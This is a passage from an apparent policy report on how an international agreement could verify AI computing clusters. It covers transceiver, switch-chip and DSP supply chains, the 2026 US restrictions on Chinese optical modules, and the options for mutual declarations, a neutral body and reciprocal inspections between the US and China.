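| Suspected sites | Inspectors can see the accelerators themselves | Keep the location secret, delay access or refuse it |
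| Switch chips | A 1% gap in Centec's output would connect only about 3,500 accelerators | Reuse imported switches or use Huawei's own chips |
| Transceivers | Their records can be compared with declared clusters | Assemble them in secret, falsify sales or use old stock |

Accelerators are the best of these to track because they do the computing that an agreement would restrict. They may also be able to help verify their own location. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes estimating a chip's location from how quickly it responds to trusted servers. An ordinary transceiver only passes signals along, so it couldn't respond to such a test.

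But records of AI chips are incomplete too. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, 1.12 million are attributed to China without a named owner. They expect further work could identify many of the remaining owners, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for worldwide.

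Electricity use is useful to monitor because a builder can't buy the power for a cluster years ahead and store it, unlike parts. Distinguishing an AI data centre from other heavy users would still require an inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten note that some American cryptocurrency sites use up to 500 megawatts, several times what the example cluster needs. The draft agreement suggests visiting aluminium smelters to check that they haven't been secretly converted into data centres. The Chinese state controls the main grid companies, so satellite images would be more independent than utility records.

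Switch chips look more promising for monitoring than transceivers because a cluster needs far fewer of them and fewer companies design them. But Centec's output is uncertain, and a cluster builder could use imported switches or Huawei's chips instead.

### Whether an agreement should include network parts

The case for leaving network parts out is that monitoring them would require a lot of access for little extra certainty. A full module balance would cover tens of millions of cheap devices and reveal the business of companies that mostly serve ordinary data centres. It could still miss enough modules to connect tens of thousands of accelerators. False alarms would take up inspectors' time and, if frequent, could make governments slower to respond to a real violation.

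The case for including networking suppliers' records in an agreement is that a cheating state would have more records to falsify. To hide a cluster, it might need false accounts from the makers of the accelerators, lasers, modules and switches, as well as from the company that installed the equipment. One inconsistency could lead to an inspection, and involving more people would increase the chance that someone would reveal the cluster. These benefits would be smaller with Huawei, which can make many of the parts itself.

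Network records would be most useful at clusters that China had already declared. A site with 20,000 accelerators on a conventional network would need roughly 80,000 to 120,000 modules. If sales records showed deliveries of 300,000, the owner might have undeclared accelerators or be sending modules elsewhere. But the site could also be using Huawei's design, which would need 360,000. Inspectors would therefore need the network plan as well as the number of modules.

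Network equipment could also help enforce limits on what declared clusters do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers limiting how much data can enter and leave a group of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to each other but an external connection that is fast enough to answer users and too slow to join a large training run. Inspectors would have to check that nobody had added transceivers and cables to get around the limit.

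On balance, an agreement should concentrate on accelerator production and challenge inspections, and use network parts only as a cross-check. Operators of declared clusters could report their network plans, switches and modules, and sellers could report switch chips and unusually large module orders. This would avoid most of the cost of tracking every module, but it would miss a state that split its purchases into small orders. China would probably accept even these limited reports only if Western suppliers had to make them too.

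## What China can see of Western programs and whether monitoring could be mutual

American companies buy most of Innolight's transceivers, so its sales staff know a good deal about how fast the United States is building AI computing. Western chip makers can tell less about China's buildout, because they know how many DSPs they sell to Chinese factories but not how many of the finished modules stay in the country. An agreement based on suppliers' records would have to make up for this difference. Trade restrictions that Washington is considering could reduce what both sides can learn.

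### What a supplier learns from an order

A transceiver order states the model, the quantity and the delivery date. The model's speed suggests which generation of accelerators the buyer is connecting. Its reach, the longest fibre it can drive, suggests the layout, because a 100-metre module serves nearby racks while a 2-kilometre one can cross a large site. Delivery dates show roughly when the buyer expects the network to be ready. Large customers also share demand forecasts, because the supplier has to reserve DSPs and lasers well before it builds the modules.

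A supplier that helps design a new product learns about a customer's plans even earlier. According to Cignal AI's *FCC Ban on New Chinese Optical Modules* (2026), Innolight has publicly said it is taking part in Google's 2.4T "Coherent Lite" project. Modules of this type are generally designed for links of several kilometres, such as those between buildings, so Innolight may know how Google plans to join separate data centres into one cluster.

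Chinese suppliers may learn even more from Google's orders. 华尔街见闻's *FCC靴子落地，国产光模块可以松一口气了？* reports that Google ordered 12 million near-packaged optical modules in April 2026 for three generations of its own accelerators, 60% from Innolight and 40% from Eoptolink. The article gives no source, so these figures are weak evidence. If they are right, the two Chinese companies know the full size of an order that covers years of Google's AI buildout.

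### Estimating American accelerators from Innolight's accounts

Outsiders don't see these orders, but they can make a rough estimate from published revenue:

Accelerators = US revenue / (price per module × modules per accelerator)

Innolight's revenue was 19.5 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, and 61.7% of it came from the United States, DealStreetAsia reports. That is about 12 billion yuan, or $1.8 billion. Cignal AI separately estimates that Innolight had $2.6 billion of data-centre revenue in the quarter and gets more than 60% of its business from the largest American cloud companies, which implies a similar figure of at least $1.6 billion.

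Frost & Sullivan puts the average 2025 price of modules of 800G and above at 2,822 yuan. At that price, 12 billion yuan would buy about 4.3 million modules, enough to connect about 850,000 accelerators at five modules each. Each row below changes one assumption.

| Change to the estimate | Modules | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 million | 850,000 |
| Four modules per accelerator | 4.3 million | 1.1 million |
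| Ten modules per accelerator, Huawei's figure for a conventional cluster | 4.3 million | 430,000 |
| Average price of 5,600 yuan, because many modules are 1.6T | 2.1 million | 430,000 |
| Only 400G modules, at 1,321 yuan | 9.1 million | 1.8 million |
| Half the modules go to ordinary computing | 4.3 million | 430,000 |

Under the combined price and ratio assumptions, an analyst in Beijing who had only the accounts could estimate only that American companies had connected between about 210,000 and 2.3 million accelerators in the quarter. Estimates of changes over time are more reliable because many of the same errors recur every quarter. Innolight's revenue nearly tripled in a year, which is good evidence that the number of accelerators being connected grew rapidly, even if the number itself is uncertain.

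Published figures for individual clusters aren't always enough to calculate the ratio of transceivers to accelerators. *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, says one cluster of Nvidia's GB200 chips needs nearly 18,500 transceivers, but doesn't say how many accelerators that cluster has.

Innolight's staff can do much better, because they know how many modules of each speed each customer bought. They could also estimate how many switches their customers use. In a three-tier fat tree, five of every six modules sit in switches, so 4.3 million modules would fill about 55,000 switches with 64 ports each. They would still be unsure of the ratio of modules to accelerators unless a customer had shared its network plan.

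### What the orders leave out

Innolight's orders cover only part of the market. Cignal AI estimates that Innolight had 34% of the world's revenue from data-centre optical components in early 2026, and that all Chinese-owned suppliers together had roughly 60%. Even if Beijing pooled the records of every Chinese-owned supplier, it would miss the sales of the others, which make up about 40% of revenue.

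The gap matters most for a cluster that the US government wanted to hide. Non-Chinese companies make a little over a third of the world's modules, or about 27 million fast modules a year at the early 2026 rate. A 100,000-accelerator cluster would need 500,000 modules, about 2% of that output, so an American builder could avoid Chinese suppliers without placing an order that stood out.

The supplier also can't learn anything from the orders about copper links, such as those that join the 72 GPUs in an Nvidia GB200 rack. A customer may have its modules delivered to a warehouse or a server factory, so the delivery address may not be where they are used. And the supplier can't tell whether the accelerators will train a new model or answer users' questions.

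China can fill some of these gaps from public sources. AsiaOne's *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (2026), a Reuters report, cites the research company Cleanview's count of 35 Microsoft data centres under construction in the United States and 134 more planned. In the Chinese press, Science and Technology Daily's *U.S. Targets Chinese Optical Transceivers at Its Own Risk* (2026) cites the bank JPMorgan's estimate that builders had not broken ground on 60% of the capacity planned for completion by 2027. Module orders can therefore run ahead of construction, so a verifier who counted them as working clusters would overestimate what the United States had running.

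Innolight may keep its customers' orders confidential even from the Chinese state, but it might have to hand them over if officials asked, because China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work. No public evidence shows that officials have used the law to obtain American transceiver orders.

### Spying through the module

AsiaOne reports that American officials are concerned that Beijing could use transceivers to steal data, install malware or disrupt data centres. This risk is different from a supplier knowing what a customer ordered.

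Cignal AI argues that Chinese transceivers pose no genuine security risk. A transceiver has no external management connection and can't store or analyse the data that passes through it. The switch or server it plugs into controls it, and that equipment is usually not Chinese. Cloud companies also often encrypt the link, so the transceiver handles only scrambled data. To steal anything useful from an 800G link, a transceiver would have to pick it out of 800 billion bits a second and then send it out of the building.

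The argument is weaker against sabotage. A fast module contains a small controller, and a hidden instruction in its software could turn off the laser on a set date without any outside connection. Because accelerators in a training run wait for the slowest link, a few hundred simultaneous failures could stop a large job. Buyers can reduce this risk by testing samples, controlling software updates and using several suppliers, but would struggle to rule out sabotage.

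No case of either kind is publicly known. Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, complains that the US government has offered no evidence of a threat. The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so, but the US government has not publicly reported an incident that would contradict it.

### The American measures of 2026

The US government has taken two formal steps that affect Chinese transceiver makers and has been preparing a third. The first began in October 2025, when Stephen Feinberg, the deputy head of the Defense Department, recommended that the department add eight companies to its list of Chinese military companies. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, they included Innolight and Eoptolink.

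The department added Innolight on 8 June 2026. The listing does not sanction Innolight or stop American companies from buying its modules, but officials often treat the list as a step towards limits on government purchases. DealStreetAsia reported that Innolight had seen no material cancellations or delays in orders since the listing, and that the company said its products were for commercial use.

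The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, took the second step. Most electronic devices need its authorisation before anyone can import or sell them in the United States. It refuses authorisation to equipment on its Covered List, a register of products that national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. On 22 July 2026, it extended this refusal to devices that contain certain parts from a company named on the list. The order, *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (FCC, 2026), describes this as closing a loophole for components.

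The rule covers "logic-bearing" parts, a very broad group. According to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Expands Covered List Prohibitions to Devices with Certain Logic-Bearing Hardware Components* (2026), it includes any digital part whose timing signals exceed 9,000 pulses a second and exempts only "dumb" parts, such as those with a purely mechanical purpose. A DSP easily meets this definition, but the list names companies such as Huawei and ZTE, not Innolight or Eoptolink. The rule could therefore block a transceiver with a Huawei DSP but would not affect an Innolight module with a Marvell DSP. Lee and Cheng (2026) reported this outcome in mid-September in *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs*.

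On 4 August, Reuters reported that the FCC was drafting a much wider measure that would ban imports of new Chinese transceiver models. According to TechNode's *Chinese optical-module makers respond to reported US restrictions on imports* (2026), Innolight replied that the FCC had issued no such document, and Eoptolink said it could not verify the report.

Some Chinese coverage later confused this draft with the separate July rule. 华尔街见闻 took the July rule's formal publication in September as a sign that the worst had not happened, but the FCC was still working on the import ban in November.

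Members of Congress from both parties also introduced a narrower bill on 25 September that would keep Chinese transceivers out of sensitive federal systems, according to AsiaOne's *US lawmakers aim to keep China's datacenter tech out of sensitive government* (2026). The bill would affect the market less than a general ban but could matter more to a Chinese verifier, because it would remove Chinese suppliers from the government clusters that Beijing would probably most want to know about.

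By 11 November 2026, the FCC had neither published the import ban nor commented on it publicly. Two of Reuters' sources said officials were considering applying it only to modules of 3.2T and above. Morgan Stanley expects production of those modules to increase in 2028 and installation to become widespread in 2029.

### Who could replace Chinese modules

Large American buyers oppose the ban. AsiaOne reports that Microsoft and a few other companies met White House officials to warn about shortages. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, argues that accelerators cloud companies have already bought could sit unconnected and unused.

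The figures support the claim that replacement would be slow. Counterpoint Research says Western makers could not take over Innolight's and Eoptolink's volume within 12 to 24 months, and expects new clusters to be delayed by several quarters if imports stop. Cignal AI puts the American maker Applied Optoelectronics' first-quarter revenue at $81 million, about 3% of Innolight's. It expects contract manufacturers such as Fabrinet to need years to expand. Assembly and testing would limit them more than lasers would.

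These objections apply mainly to a ban on current products. If the rule started at 3.2T, Western companies would have two to three years to add production lines before customers needed large numbers of modules. Cignal AI expects Innolight to be a leading maker of 3.2T modules, so Innolight would lose a major future market. The House committee on China wants the FCC to go ahead, arguing that a company on the Pentagon's list should not be connecting American data centres.

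It is also unclear which modules a ban would cover. Cignal AI says it doesn't know whether the rule would depend on the company or the country of manufacture, though it thinks the Reuters report hints at the company. A company-based rule would cover modules from Innolight's plants in Thailand. The law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *The FCC's Next Move on Supply Chain Security* (2026) that the FCC's recent additions to the Covered List depend on where a product is made, regardless of who owns the factory. A transceiver rule like that could also cover American companies' modules assembled abroad. Those companies could apply for temporary approval but would have to disclose their full supply chain and plan to move production to the United States.

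### What separation would do to each side's view

A ban on new transceiver models would only gradually reduce what China can learn about American data-centre construction. Innolight would keep selling older models, and data centres would need spares for years. But by about 2029, China might be able to learn only about the slower part of the American network from Innolight's orders.

China could see less of Western AI programs even without a ban. If American companies move to switches with co-packaged optics, module makers will receive fewer orders for separate transceivers. 华尔街见闻 says foreign chip factories such as Taiwan's TSMC lead in making the silicon optical chips for these switches. Some Chinese suppliers would remain, since the Chinese parts maker TFC is among Nvidia's public partners for its co-packaged switches, but a supplier of small optical parts would learn less than one that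 sold the whole module.

The first effect for the United States could be a clearer view of China. The 500,000 DSPs for a 100,000-accelerator cluster are now only about 1% of what Chinese module makers use in a year. They would be about 3% if the makers lost all their foreign sales and built only the roughly 17 million fast modules that China buys each year. A verifier with DSP makers' records would also have fewer exports to subtract.

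That advantage probably wouldn't last. Chinese companies would have a stronger reason to replace American DSPs, and they would have idle production lines to build modules for an undeclared cluster. American cloud companies would also stop inspecting Chinese factories before placing orders. Those inspections now give American engineers a regular, commercially accepted way to see how many production lines a plant has and what they make. Getting similar access for inspectors under an agreement would take years of negotiation.

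Retaliation could further reduce what each side sees. Cignal AI thinks China could restrict exports of materials for indium phosphide lasers and for optical isolators, small parts that stop light from reflecting back into a laser. Western laser makers would then look for suppliers elsewhere, and Beijing would lose the information it gets from their licence applications.

### What each side can see now

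The table compares the two sides part by part.

| Part | Main makers | Who sells to the other side | What companies publish | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transceivers | Innolight, Eoptolink (China); Coherent (US) | Chinese makers sell to American cloud companies | Revenue, often by region | Orders by customer, speed and date |
| DSPs | Marvell, Broadcom (US) | American companies sell to Chinese module makers | Revenue by region | Number sold to each factory, and how many stay in China |
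| Lasers | Lumentum, Coherent (US); Mitsubishi, Sumitomo (Japan); Yuanjie (China) | American and Japanese companies sell to Chinese module makers | Revenue; unit sales for Yuanjie | Most buyers' names; Huawei's own production |
| Indium phosphide wafers | AXT (US-owned, made in China); Yunnan Germanium (China) | Suppliers in China sell to foreign laser makers | Some capacity plans | Details of export licences |
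| Switch chips | Broadcom, Nvidia, Cisco (US); Huawei, Centec (China) | American companies sell to Chinese buyers; little goes the other way | Revenue; Centec's total for switch chips | Unit sales; Huawei's production |

China's main advantage is that its companies sell the finished module, one step from the data centre, so they can better tell where it will be used. An American maker of DSPs, the signal-processing chips inside modules, sells to a factory whose products could end up in Virginia, Malaysia or Inner Mongolia. The United States has the advantage in switch chips, because Broadcom and Nvidia know which Chinese customers buy from them and no Chinese company knows as much about American purchases. Broadcom and Nvidia will learn less as Chinese buyers move to Centec and Huawei.

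China also has less need for monitoring to learn about American programs, because American companies announce large data centres, seek planning permission for them and discuss spending with investors every quarter. The United States would gain more from new information on Chinese clusters, so Beijing would probably want something in return.

### Matching suppliers' declarations

In the simplest form of mutual monitoring, each government would collect sales records from its suppliers and purchase records from its buyers, then exchange them. Neither government would control both records of a cross-border sale. If Innolight reported selling 500,000 modules to an American company and that company reported buying 300,000, the two governments would have a discrepancy of 200,000 modules to investigate.

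Quarterly totals would be too crude for this comparison. By the earlier estimate, Innolight sends American customers about 330,000 modules a week. Some would leave the factory in one quarter and arrive in the next, so each side would have to list individual shipments. The seller and the final buyer could also report the same module under different names. Innolight sells outside China under the TeraHop name, and Cignal AI says the American switch maker Cisco might put its own label on an Innolight module.

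Both governments could use definitions in their declarations similar to those the FCC has proposed, though the FCC's proposals concern only products for the American market. Wiley reports that under one proposal a device could have several producers, including any company with substantial control over its design, manufacture or assembly. Another would require applicants to list a device's hardware parts.

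Companies would worry most about revealing future products and prices. The declarations could leave out prices and cover only completed deliveries, which would also lower the risk of breaking competition law by helping rivals coordinate. Delaying the declarations by three months would protect more secrets but give a cheating state more time.

The method's main weakness is sales within one country. If Innolight supplied a secret Chinese cluster, or Coherent a secret American one, the same government would control both the seller's and the buyer's reports. The exchange would also be uneven, because China could check a large share of American module purchases against its own makers' records, while the United States could check only the foreign parts in Chinese modules. Both governments could make the exchange more even by starting with switch chips, but Huawei would then have to disclose production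 that it now keeps entirely to itself.

### A neutral body

Both sides could instead send their records to an international body that compared them and reported only the mismatches. This would keep Marvell's customer list from Beijing and Huawei's from Washington. The body could keep even less data if companies submitted a coded fingerprint of each shipment record. The buyer's and seller's fingerprints would match only if their records were identical, so inspectors would need to open only the records that didn't match. But a mistyped date would also produce a mismatch, so staff would spend much of their time on clerical errors.

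Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, both countries already declare imports and exports of certain chemicals to an international organisation in The Hague. Figures from importing and exporting countries have often disagreed, partly because governments applied different rules to mixtures and to deliveries around the end of the year. Transceivers are easier to count than chemicals, but the two governments would still need to agree on details such as how to treat repaired modules and customer samples.

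Competition law would be easier to satisfy than if companies exchanged data directly, though publishing totals could still raise legal problems. American competition agencies once had guidance, written for healthcare but used more widely, on when rivals could safely share data through a third party. The data had to be at least three months old and come from at least five companies, with none accounting for more than 25% of a published figure. A world total for transceivers would have failed the last condition because Innolight's share is 34%. The agencies withdrew the guidance in 2023, so an agreement would probably need its own legal protection for the companies.

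Military purchases are a harder problem because both governments would want to exempt some of them, and even a small exemption could cover a large cluster. If China could exempt 2% of the 17 million fast modules it buys in a year, those 340,000 modules would be enough for 68,000 accelerators at five modules each. Giving both countries the same percentage would also give the larger exemption to whichever bought more. A fixed limit of 50,000 modules per country would be fairer and would cover only 10,000 accelerators, but neither government could check that the other had stayed within it without seeing the exempt sites.

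The neutral body would also be an attractive target for spies, because it would hold the most complete record of who was building AI computing. Keeping only fingerprints would reduce the damage from a leak. But like a direct exchange, the body would miss domestic sales that a state concealed.

### Reciprocal inspections

Inspections could find undeclared clusters. Each country might receive the same number of visits a year, split between factories and data centres, but this would give unequal coverage. At 20 visits a year, Chinese inspectors would need more than eight years to see just the 169 data centres that Microsoft is building or planning in the United States. They would have to choose sites at random or follow up on mismatched records.

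Factory visits would involve other governments. Innolight makes modules in Thailand, so inspectors would need Thai consent. TSMC makes the leading American DSPs in Taiwan, whose government Beijing doesn't recognise. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities in Taiwan even though Taiwan isn't a member, which is a precedent for getting around this problem. But a dispute over access to TSMC, the world's most important chip manufacturer, would be much harder to settle quietly.

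Trade secrets are most exposed under this design. An inspector in Suzhou could see the modules Innolight was developing for Google, and an inspector in an American data centre could learn the centre's network layout. Each side could use inspectors from other countries and limit them to counting equipment and reading serial numbers. Competition law would matter less than under the other two designs, as long as inspectors passed nothing to rival companies.

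Both governments would insist on some right to refuse a visit. The US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. If an AI agreement copied that exception, either state could use it to hide a military cluster. Limiting the number of refusals and requiring a discussion after each would make the exception harder to abuse.

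Inspections also offer the best protection against cheating, because a government can more easily order two companies to make their records match than hide a building that uses 100 megawatts. Suppliers' records would help decide where to send inspectors. Inspections would be the most valuable part of a mutual agreement, but also the part both governments are least likely to accept early. A trial could begin with a few declared data centres and an exchange of data on switch-chip sales, so that each side could test the procedures before opening anything more sensitive.

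### Chinese views on verification

No Chinese government proposal for monitoring transceivers or switch chips is publicly known. Official comments on transceivers are about trade. The Chinese embassy in Washington told Reuters that the United States was stretching the idea of national security to suppress Chinese companies, and Science and Technology Daily says a ban would mostly hurt American data centres. Neither discusses whether sales records could support an arms-control agreement.

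Beijing's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports risk-based testing and assessment of AI, but its broader statements on AI say little about checking another state's computing. The initiative also opposes using unilateral measures to disrupt the AI supply chain. Chinese diplomats could cite that passage against any monitoring scheme that resembled American export controls.

China's record on arms control is mixed. It has long supported a binding verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention, which has none, and criticised the United States for ending talks on one in 2001. On nuclear weapons, it has refused to join American and Russian limits, arguing that those countries have far larger arsenals and should reduce them first. It could make the same argument about AI, since the largest American cloud companies spend many times as much as their Chinese counterparts.

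Some Chinese scientists have been more open to verification. In Venice in September 2024, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and other Chinese researchers joined Western colleagues in calling for research on how to verify AI safety. Their statement mentioned audits, software records and physical restrictions on AI chips as possible methods. The signatories spoke for themselves, and the statement did not mention transceivers or switches.

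Chinese law would also need to change, or at least provide an exception, because under the supply-chain order of March 2026 foreign inspectors would need explicit permission to collect the records that an agreement required. Chinese negotiators might ask Washington to drop the transceiver ban in return. With that trade, American inspectors would get access to the factories, American companies could keep buying the factories' modules, and the two sides would still have cross-border sales that make their records worth comparing.
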